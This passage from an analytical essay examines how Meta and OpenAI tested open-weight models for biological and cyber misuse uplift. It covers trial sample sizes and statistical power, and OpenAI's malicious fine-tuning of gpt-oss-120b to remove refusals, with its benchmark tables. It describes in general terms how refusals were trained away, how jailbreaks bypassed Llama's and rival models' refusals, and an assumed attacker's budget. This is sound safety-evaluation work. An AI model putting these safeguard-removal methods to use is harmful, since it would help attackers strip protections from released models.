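If Meta recruited 62 people, as it did for the cyberattack trial, they would have formed 31 pairs, and the trial could reliably have detected only effects of about one standard deviation or more.

An improvement of 0.9 standard deviations is large. If scores follow a bell curve, it would lift an average plan above about 82% of the plans that people write with the internet alone. Smaller effects could still be dangerous, because the best plans matter more than the average one. Suppose that 2% of plans written without a model are good enough to cause alarm. If a model improves every plan by half a standard deviation, that share triples to 6%. A trial with 20 pairs in each group would detect an improvement of that size only about one time in three.

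The separate comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one because each uses fewer pairs. If half of the 20 pairs with a model used the 405-billion-parameter version, comparing those ten with the 20 control pairs would reliably detect only an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. For biological scenarios alone, with ten pairs on each side, the minimum would be about 1.3. A trial too small to detect an effect in the whole sample will usually find none in the subgroups either. Meta doesn't mention a comparison of low-skill with moderate-skill pairs, though it chose these groups for the trial.

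Without a sample size or a confidence interval, "no significant uplift" could describe very different results. In a trial with 20 pairs per group, the pairs using the model might have scored 0.4 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +1.0, which would be a reason to run a larger trial before releasing the weights. With 200 pairs per group, they might have scored 0.05 standard deviations higher, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.25, which would be good evidence that the model makes little difference to written plans.

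*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of developers' testing on the website AI Lab Watch, makes the same complaint. Its entry for Meta's chemical and biological trial reads "few details; results not reported". That is slightly harsh, since Meta did report its conclusion, though no other results. The review ranks Meta's testing well below that of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but above every other company's. It also criticises Meta for very poor elicitation, but the detailed evidence comes from the cybersecurity tests. The criticism fits this trial less well, because participants had a model with search, a document library and code execution.

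Developers have a good reason to keep the plans, the detailed scoring criteria and the experts' comments secret, since all of these could help an attacker. Ho and Berg (2025), of the AI research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accept this reason in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. But they doubt that it explains all of the secrecy, because developers often leave out important details that seem harmless. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result creates extra work and delay.

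If Meta published the number of pairs, the average score and the standard deviation for each group in its trial, readers could calculate a confidence interval. Other researchers could also combine the trial with RAND's and OpenAI's for a more precise estimate than any of the three gives alone. These six numbers would be harmless. RAND published its team counts and average scores without revealing any attack plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, goes further and plots each participant's total score in its uplift study.

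The trial provides modest evidence about written plans. It makes it unlikely that Llama 3 turned unskilled pairs into excellent planners within six hours, because so large a change would probably have shown up even in a small trial. Meta's finding also agrees with the null results from RAND and OpenAI, but those trials were small, and nobody can judge how much Meta's adds without knowing how many pairs took part.

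### From a written plan to a laboratory

Meta described the trial more broadly to the public than in its technical report. The report says the trial assessed whether Llama 3 could help people "plan such attacks". Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), an announcement published with the weights, describes a test of whether the 405-billion-parameter model could help malicious actors "plan or carry out attacks". It adds that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift". But nobody in the trial carried out any part of a plan. The judges scored each plan's probability of success, but they could only estimate it from the text.

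The announcement also replaces "significant" with "meaningful". As with the cyberattack trial, Meta did not say how large an uplift it would consider meaningful.

Someone who has written a plan still has to find equipment, obtain materials without attracting attention and make each step work. Making the steps work depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Ho and Berg single out somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill people acquire through repetition, and name the Llama 3 trial as a text-based test that does not capture it. They add that existing tests cover access to laboratories and other infrastructure only marginally at best.

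Walsh had already described the RAND and OpenAI studies as tests of "sub-components" of a biological threat. Results on one component can overstate or understate a model's effect on the whole threat. A model might improve a written plan but make no difference to someone who cannot carry out the first step. It might also add little to the plan but help a beginner a great deal later, when an experiment fails and they do not know why. Participants in a planning exercise run no experiments, so they never need that kind of help.

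RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the argument, made by many sceptics, that even a model that writes excellent plans adds little danger if manual skill is the main obstacle to making bioweapons. It warns that assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded in the difficult chemical work needed for a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases, it identifies elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe. It also reports that three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's trial, all gave accurate instructions when questioned.

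Llama 3.1's accurate instructions are consistent with Meta's null finding. The control pairs may have found the same information online, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. RAND had no group working without a model, so its dialogues are evidence of what the models can explain, not of uplift. The dialogues weaken the claim that the necessary knowledge can't be put into words, but nobody followed the instructions, so they don't show that a beginner could act on them. A bomb-maker's success with chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living organisms.

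Ho and Berg take a position between the two. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles, but that only physical experiments can settle the matter. Even these could mislead if they provide a well-equipped laboratory, which removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, or if they last only a few weeks, which is much less time than a determined attacker would take. Meta's trial supports no conclusion about laboratory work.

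### A modified Llama 3

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised Meta's work as "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the group argued that Meta appeared to have tested only the version trained to avoid dangerous answers. It noted that Llama 2's safeguards had been removed cheaply, and it saw no evidence that Meta had checked how much Llama 3 could help with biological weapons without its safeguards.

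The group inferred this from Meta's silence and qualified it with "as far as we can tell." Meta does not state whether the model in this trial refused requests. It may have used a helpful-only version, as it did in its phishing tests that month, and could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification. If the model refused, the null finding has the same weakness as RAND's. If it did not, the finding reflects what Llama 3 could contribute, which is much more relevant to a release of weights.

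Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, raised a similar objection to both of Meta's human trials. He also noted that Meta had released the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Someone who downloads it has no refusals to remove, though it is harder to use because it continues a text instead of answering questions. A well-known jailbreaker found a way around the ordinary version's refusals on the day of release.

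Even a test of a version that does not refuse can miss what people will later make from the weights, because they can use training methods that did not exist at the time of the test. OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering, and a reader commenting on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* expected others to reproduce the method and apply it to open weights. A developer that had tested its model without such training would then have significantly underestimated what people could build from it.

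Meta's search tools and document library resembled some of what an attacker could add, but Meta does not report any attempt to train the model further in biology or chemistry. The earlier studies offer only slight evidence on the effect of such training. In the Llama 2 hackathon, $20 of virology training made no noticeable difference, though a serious attempt might have worked better. The conclusion that a modified Llama 3 would be no more help than the internet has the least support of any that people might draw from the trial, but it matters most for the decision to release the weights.

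Meta seems never to have publicly answered the criticism of this trial. The reply from Joshua Saxe that thezvi quotes was about the company's cybersecurity tests. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological threats but did not share the results. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines the company's risk thresholds for weapons by how much uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario. Applying such a threshold requires an estimate of the uplift and a range of uncertainty around it, and Meta published neither for Llama 3.

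## Why OpenAI tested a deliberately modified gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. On the same day OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it for harm. The study's method, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), was to train gpt-oss-120b further so that it stopped refusing and performed as well as possible in biology or hacking, and then test the result.

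"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" justifies the new method by criticising earlier open releases. It says that developers, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. The criticism is right about refusal tests but incomplete about Llama 3, because it leaves out Meta's two human trials. It still partly applies, since Meta did not report training Llama 3 further in hacking, biology or chemistry before testing it.

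Eric Wallace, the lead author, called the work a "first of its kind safety analysis", as Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported. Gopal and colleagues had already tested a modified Llama 2 in 2023, but they were outsiders working on a model that anyone could already download. OpenAI modified and tested its own model using its best training methods before release, when it could still withhold the weights.

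### The months before the release

In early 2025, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" in withholding weights. In the same answer, quoted by Willison, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. Altman announced an open model in March. Goldman (2025) called the eventual release a strategic response to open-source competition in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

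OpenAI first planned to launch the model in June. Altman postponed that date because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), so the first delay was apparently not about safety. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman delayed it again. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark explaining the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the model can't be retired.

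Six days after that announcement, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI treated this system as High in biology, the level at which its rules require special safeguards. Wallace and colleagues cite this as a reason that testing the biological abilities of gpt-oss was especially important. OpenAI released gpt-oss about three weeks later than planned and did not specify in its paper or model card which tests it ran in the extra weeks.

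### What High means for a model that anyone can download

The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company rewrote in April. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and the Critical level if it opens a new route.

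In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the work of finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

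OpenAI's framework allows it to deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The framework's suggested safeguards against malicious users are refusals that withstand attempts to get around them, monitoring of use, and access only for trusted people. None of these would still work after the weights were published. It's hard to see how OpenAI could have met the condition while releasing the weights of a High model, though it did not explicitly rule out doing so. The framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a High system without comparable protection, but OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival even then. That would be difficult with a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

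In the framework, OpenAI also called for testers to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it "if the weights will be released". OpenAI had set out this principle three months before the July delay.

### Two questions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out what the company wanted to know:

1. Could attackers fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
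2. Would releasing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

OpenAI answered no to both. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed the evidence on the first question, weighing test scores alongside other information rather than applying a fixed formula. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for the third danger that the framework tracks, AI systems that speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues judged the model to be far from High in that category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

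The first question is close to one about absolute risk. Its baseline is the tools of 2021, so the threshold stays the same when another company releases a stronger model. The second is about marginal risk, so its answer depends on what other companies have already released. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both, because a series of releases that each add little could still reach High. A developer that asked only the first question could also release a model just below High but well ahead of every other open model.

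OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it can do little about an open model after release. But being unable to correct a mistake is also a reason to worry more about absolute risk. The argument makes better sense as a point about safeguards, because once these are gone, a release does extra harm only through abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere.

### The assumed attacker

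Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker who knows machine learning and the computing systems for large-scale training well. This attacker can collect specialised data on harmful subjects and has a large budget, for example seven figures in US dollars for computing time. But the attacker lacks both the expertise and the computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

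The budget and that last condition fit together less neatly than they seem to. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour costs $2 to rent, that is

2,100,000 × $2 = $4.2 million

which is also a seven-figure sum. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for a repeat of the main training run. The real obstacle would be everything else, such as preparing the data, knowing how to do it, and paying for the failed experiments before a run that works. The assumption is really about expertise, which is harder to put a number on than money and may spread as companies publish their methods.

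The skilled attacker and the person who uses the model may also be different people. The High threshold in biology concerns novices, who are unlikely to run a million-dollar training programme. But a capable group could modify the model and then share it, or work with people who lack its skills. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They see their approach as a way to estimate the upper limit of what novices could gain.

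These assumptions exclude governments and large companies that can train their own models. This is reasonable because they have less need of gpt-oss, though a free model could still save them time. The High threshold also mostly leaves out experts in biology. The Critical threshold covers experts, but only for developing highly dangerous new threats, so a model that helped a trained virologist produce a known threat faster might count towards neither threshold. This gap matters because experts may gain more from a model than novices do, and there was a hint of this in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

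The assumptions also leave out people who don't intend harm. A well-funded laboratory doing legitimate research might train gpt-oss on far more biological data than OpenAI collected, then publish the resulting model, which others could misuse. Wallace and colleagues mention that harmless training can produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but they did not simulate a project on that scale.

The tests' largest omission is future attackers. Wallace described the analysis as a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm, but OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because methods keep improving. The framework's assumption is safer for weights that stay available permanently. The tests could at most bound what a skilled attacker could do with the methods of August 2025.

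### Training away refusals and training for a domain

Both kinds of modification used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rewards good attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. OpenAI had already used this method extensively to make gpt-oss reason through problems, and the researchers continued with the same internal software. They expected the model to improve in particular areas without a dramatic change in general ability.

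OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that doesn't refuse requests, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe ones. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, stayed about the same. The stable scores matter because crude retraining can make a model less capable, and testing a weakened model would underestimate the danger.

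The second modification added training in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers trained the non-refusing model to search the web while reasoning, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' results. They also trained it on public and in-house biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it lagged furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a command-line environment with standard security tools. They held out professional-level challenges for testing and blocked websites containing solutions.

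OpenAI probably has better software and staff than most attackers, which makes the test stricter. In other respects, a patient attacker might be more thorough. Wallace and colleagues call their training data relatively small and note, for instance, that it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tool set-ups and did not repeat the earliest stage of training, in which a model absorbs most of its factual knowledge. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biological material out of the data for that stage, and an attacker could try to put some of it back.

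OpenAI sensibly kept the modified weights private and published only a general description of the training, so outsiders cannot examine the models behind the conclusions. Wallace and colleagues also did not publish the cost of their training runs, so readers can't tell how much of the hypothetical seven-figure budget they used.

### The yardstick and the rivals

The comparison models had two different jobs. OpenAI o3, a closed reasoning model that the company had judged to be below High, served as the yardstick for the first question. The reasoning is a chain of two inequalities:

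modified gpt-oss < o3 < High

The modified model is below High if it is no more capable than o3 and o3 is itself below High. The first premise depends on whether the tests cover the abilities that matter. The second depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, which OpenAI based largely on the same kinds of test, so a skill that the tests miss could undermine both. The comparison is less informative when a model beats o3, because that model might still be below High. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far above o3 the threshold lies.

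For the second question, OpenAI needed other open-weight models. This is how it set them up for its own biology tests:

| Model | Developer | Version tested | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | released, non-refusing and fully modified | with and without |
| o3 | OpenAI | helpful-only | yes |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | as released | no |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | as released | no |
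| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | as released | no |

When the Chinese models refused, the researchers used prompts designed to get around the refusals. They also tested a Perplexity research product, apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing would add. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison. The ordinary version of o3 was enough because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

Helpful-only o3 also served as an estimate of the help attackers might already get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The estimate is generous because OpenAI can watch for such attempts and block accounts.

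OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain all the rival open models, so it gave them no malicious fine-tuning. If an unmodified rival still matches the modified gpt-oss, an attacker gains little from the release. A lead for the modified gpt-oss is much harder to interpret, because it may be due only to the extra training. Suppose the modified gpt-oss scores 60% on a test and an unmodified rival scores 55%. If the same training would raise the rival's score by ten points, to 65%, the rival is the better tool for an attacker and gpt-oss adds nothing on that test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case.

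The list also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added the other two models when they came out. It then relied on them in concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss had not changed. Goldman reports that in its general launch tests, however, OpenAI declined to compare the ordinary abilities of gpt-oss with those of DeepSeek or Qwen and left that to others.

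### A study without participants

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by having the models answer questions or attack practice systems. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of other models and, in biology, with those of human experts. OpenAI did not run a human uplift trial.

Testing without human participants let the researchers add two competing models in the middle of the study, which would have been almost impossible in a trial that needed new participants for each model. They could also test several versions of gpt-oss without giving a dangerous one to dozens of people. Large differences between participants had left Meta's trials able to detect only big effects. OpenAI's tests avoided that source of variation, although some of the model scores still had confidence intervals several percentage points wide.

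The main limitation is that the tests did not measure uplift. The High threshold in biology concerns what a novice can do with the model compared with the tools available in 2021, but the study included no novices and did not make that comparison. Expert scores on the same questions are not a substitute, because a model can outscore experts on a written test and still be useless to a beginner who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, or help that beginner a great deal despite scoring below the experts. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless proxies for important steps, so the verdict on High is an inference from these proxies.

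In cybersecurity, the lack of human participants matters less because OpenAI's definition of High is mostly about automation. If a model repeatedly fails to complete an attack by itself, that is good evidence against this danger. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April rules, argues that AI may greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A test of the model working alone would miss that help, which Meta's cyberattack trial, though flawed, was designed to detect.

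## The gpt-oss biology results against other open models

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss-120b with other models on four main biology tests. Other open-weight models already did about as well on questions about facts and plans. gpt-oss generally did better than those models on questions about why a laboratory experiment had failed, but worse than o3 and well below the best human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded from these results that releasing the model would add very little biological risk.

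### Four tests and their human baselines

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find and fix a serious error in a published laboratory procedure. Each question describes the faulty procedure and the result of following it. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and made them harder by asking for short written answers, which GPT-4o marked. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline of 54%. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same figure but calls it the experts' consensus, and puts the median expert at 42%.

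Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, which had also written the tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, helped design the questions. A language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and human experts score roughly 20%. The ordinary gpt-oss refused many questions only on this test, because most questions on the other three are harmless.

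The Tacit Knowledge test is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work. OpenAI has not published the questions, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The 80% baseline is a consensus score, the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer was right. A consensus usually scores higher than individual experts because their mistakes differ. The expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%, so a model scoring 70% would be above expert level by that measure but below the consensus baseline.

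OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that are not on the web. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each describing what happened after someone got a step wrong. OpenAI kept 52 procedures after other experts checked them. Twelve experts answered one question per procedure, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so the questions are hard even for people who do this kind of work.

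### The scores

Wallace and colleagues published their scores in a bar chart. The table gives a reading of that chart, in percent.

| Model | Web browsing | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting­Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | no | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, non-refusing | no | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, non-refusing | yes | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
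| gpt-oss, tuned for biology | yes | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | no | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | no | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | no | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, non-refusing | yes | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human baseline | – | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

These figures match the paper's text on every comparison except the one between the tuned model and o3 on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model won by one point, but the chart appears to show o3 ahead by about one point. The model card also ranks o3 first on this test. A one-point difference in either direction is too small to matter. On the other tests, the tuned model trailed o3 by half a point on Gryphon Free Response, 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench and 11 points on ProtocolQA.

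Wallace and colleagues tested a checkpoint saved shortly before training ended, while OpenAI tested the released version for the model card, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. The main findings of the two documents agree. In the model card, every model scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, below 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, and between 63% and 80% on Tacit Knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues call the tuned gpt-oss generally the most capable of the open models, but its lead varied by benchmark. On Tacit Knowledge it was about level with Kimi K2. On Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 scored a few points higher, which the researchers attribute to noise. On ProtocolQA it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the unmodified released model, without web access, scored significantly higher than the other three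 models. The tuned model answered 25.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 18.4% for DeepSeek R1.

### Refusals, browsing and biology training

Each gpt-oss version in the table differs from the one before it by a single change, so subtracting each row from the next shows roughly what that change added.

| Change | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting­Bench |
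|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Adding browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Training on biology | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

By far the largest gain came from removing refusals, and it appeared only on the one test with openly dangerous questions. The released model already had the ability, but its refusals had hidden it, and the training added no knowledge of biology.

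Browsing helped most on the Tacit Knowledge test, probably because some of its questions are so obscure that a person would have to track down a paper's author to answer them. The biology training added less than five points on each test.

The small gains on troubleshooting are surprising because OpenAI trained gpt-oss partly on this skill. The researchers had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. They also used BioLP-bench, a public test of how well models understand laboratory protocols. After this training, the ProtocolQA score rose by 2.6 points, or about three questions out of 108.

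This kind of training may do little for troubleshooting, or the training data may not have been good enough. Errors that o3 inserts into a text may look quite different from those a student makes in the lab, and Wallace and colleagues describe their data as small and incomplete. An attacker with a large collection of real failed experiments might get further, so the result is stronger evidence about OpenAI's training data than about the model's limits.

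### Two checks on what the tuning might have missed

Besides filtering out dangerous biological material, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets in the first stage of gpt-oss's training. To estimate how much an attacker could gain by putting the missing material back, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models did about equally well.

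Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that using less biology data had not made gpt-oss noticeably safer, and that an attacker may therefore not quickly gain much by putting the data back. The second conclusion is weaker, because the two models differ in other ways, any of which could have offset the effect of the data. Halving a dataset also leaves most facts in it at least once, whereas removing the most dangerous documents could leave real gaps. The researchers acknowledge in their list of limitations that restoring the filtered documents could add more than their own training did.

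The researchers also checked whether gpt-oss would do better with more attempts. They had the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question many times independently and took its most common answer, but this made no difference. Voting corrects random errors, but not errors the model makes consistently. For example, if a model picks the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer.

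Someone with a failed experiment could ask for five possible causes and test them one after another, succeeding if any was right, rather than settle on one answer by voting. OpenAI published how often at least one of many attempts succeeded in its hacking tests, but not in its biology tests. The troubleshooting scores may therefore understate the help available to someone with the time and materials to try several suggestions.

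### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, whose staff had helped to run the Llama 2 hackathon, worked with OpenAI on four further tests of the tuned model:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about problems in virology experiments. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used only the 101 questions that do not need them. Expert virologists average 22% on the original test, which includes images.
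- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions on rare knowledge that only a few specialists have.

SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that it keeps the last three private and designed them to capture abilities that matter for real misuse, "not just textbook knowledge".

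The tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across the four tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The near tie with o3 is less reassuring than the result on OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was clearly better at troubleshooting. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, partly because the VCT tests practical knowledge relevant to creating animal pathogens. If they are right, the 11-point gap between gpt-oss and o3 on ProtocolQA matters less than the near tie on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold, so a tie would still leave gpt-oss below it, but with no visible margin between the two models.

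OpenAI gives a more favourable account in the model card, reporting that SecureBio found the tuned model generally better than DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This judgement covers the four tests as well as long design tasks, tasks the models worked through as agents, and questioning by hand. Both accounts could be accurate if gpt-oss matches o3 on short questions but falls behind on longer work. OpenAI published no scores for the longer tasks, so readers cannot check this.

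Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished, and OpenAI did not run these four tests on them. It relied on its own tests to show that they had caught up.

### Rivals that nobody had modified

OpenAI did not give the three open rivals the training and browsing that it gave gpt-oss. An attacker can modify any of these models, so the comparison does not show which would help an attacker most. Wallace and colleagues reply that they expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher is more capable. By the same reasoning, the comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, and correcting it would strengthen their conclusion.

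They are right about the direction of the error. Let *t* be the number of points a rival would gain from the same treatment. Then

true lead of gpt-oss = tuned gpt-oss − (unmodified rival + *t*)

An attacker whose training made a rival worse could go back to the original weights, so *t* cannot be less than zero. The published lead is therefore the largest that the true lead could be, apart from noise. Here it is for each test, against the best open rival:

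| Test | Best open rival | Lead of tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Kimi K2 | 1.1 − *t* |
| Gryphon Free Response | Qwen3 Thinking | −5.3 − *t* |
| ProtocolQA | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4.4 − *t* |
| TroubleshootingBench | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.3 − *t* |

The reply works well for the first two tests. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss has no lead. On Tacit Knowledge, even a small *t* would remove its lead, and some evidence suggests *t* would be large. DeepSeek R1-0528 alone scored 68.7%, while Perplexity's research product, apparently DeepSeek R1 with browsing, scored 75.5%, practically the same as the tuned gpt-oss.

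For troubleshooting, the reply shows only that the true lead is no larger than 4.4 or 7.3 points. OpenAI's modifications raised gpt-oss's TroubleshootingBench score by 2.7 points in total. If DeepSeek R1 gained the same amount, gpt-oss would still lead by 4.6 points, the same as before any modification. To catch up, DeepSeek R1 would have to gain 7.3 points, nearly three times as much as gpt-oss did. That could happen, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of this type and may have had less left to gain, but nobody has tested it. SecureBio's comparison suggests that browsing alone would not eliminate gpt-oss's lead, though OpenAI cautions that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek R1 added some uncertainty.

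OpenAI relied on two newer open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, for its conclusion, but they strengthened its case on only one of the four tests. On Tacit Knowledge, Kimi K2 raised the best open score by about six points. Neither model scored higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, and on Gryphon Free Response DeepSeek R1 was already ahead of the tuned gpt-oss.

A rough average over the four tests supports OpenAI's overall judgement. The non-refusing gpt-oss averages 43.9% without browsing, and DeepSeek R1 averages 46.3% under nearly the same conditions. Browsing raises gpt-oss's average to 48.1%, and the biology training raises it to 50.3%. But the average gives the four skills equal weight, and they wouldn't be equally useful to an attacker. Someone who already has a plan but keeps failing in the laboratory needs help with troubleshooting, and gpt-oss was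 the best of the open models tested at that.

The scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single data-centre chip, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need far more hardware. If two models give equally good answers, more people can use the one that is cheaper to run and retrain. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility among their study's limitations but did not try to measure it.

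### How firm the troubleshooting lead is

TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, each worth 1.9 points, so the released model's 4.6-point lead over DeepSeek R1 amounts to between two and three questions. A score such as 25.7% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 52, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs. Repeating the test measures how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not whether a different set of 52 questions would produce the same ranking.

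If the questions are a random sample of all the problems that the experts could have written, a score of 23% has a standard error of up to

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 52) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 points

The difference between two models can be estimated more precisely than this if both tend to miss the same questions, but a lead of 4.6 points could still easily shrink or grow on a new set of questions. Wallace and colleagues call the lead statistically significant and report 95% confidence intervals, but they do not explain whether the intervals account for the choice of questions. If not, the lead is significant only for these 52 questions.

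ProtocolQA offers little support for the lead. The released gpt-oss scored 2.7 points more than DeepSeek R1, but the non-refusing version scored 1.3 points less. ProtocolQA questions are harmless and the model did not refuse them, so removing refusals should have made almost no difference, yet the score fell by four points. Either the training to remove refusals slightly damaged the model or four points is within the test's noise, and in both cases a lead of two or three points means little.

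The uncertainty also weakens OpenAI's conclusion. As with the null findings in Meta's trials, failing to find a clear advance does not show that there is none. OpenAI does not specify in the paper or the model card how many points would have counted as a significant advance, so it could have described a somewhat larger lead in the same words.

### From test scores to a real novice

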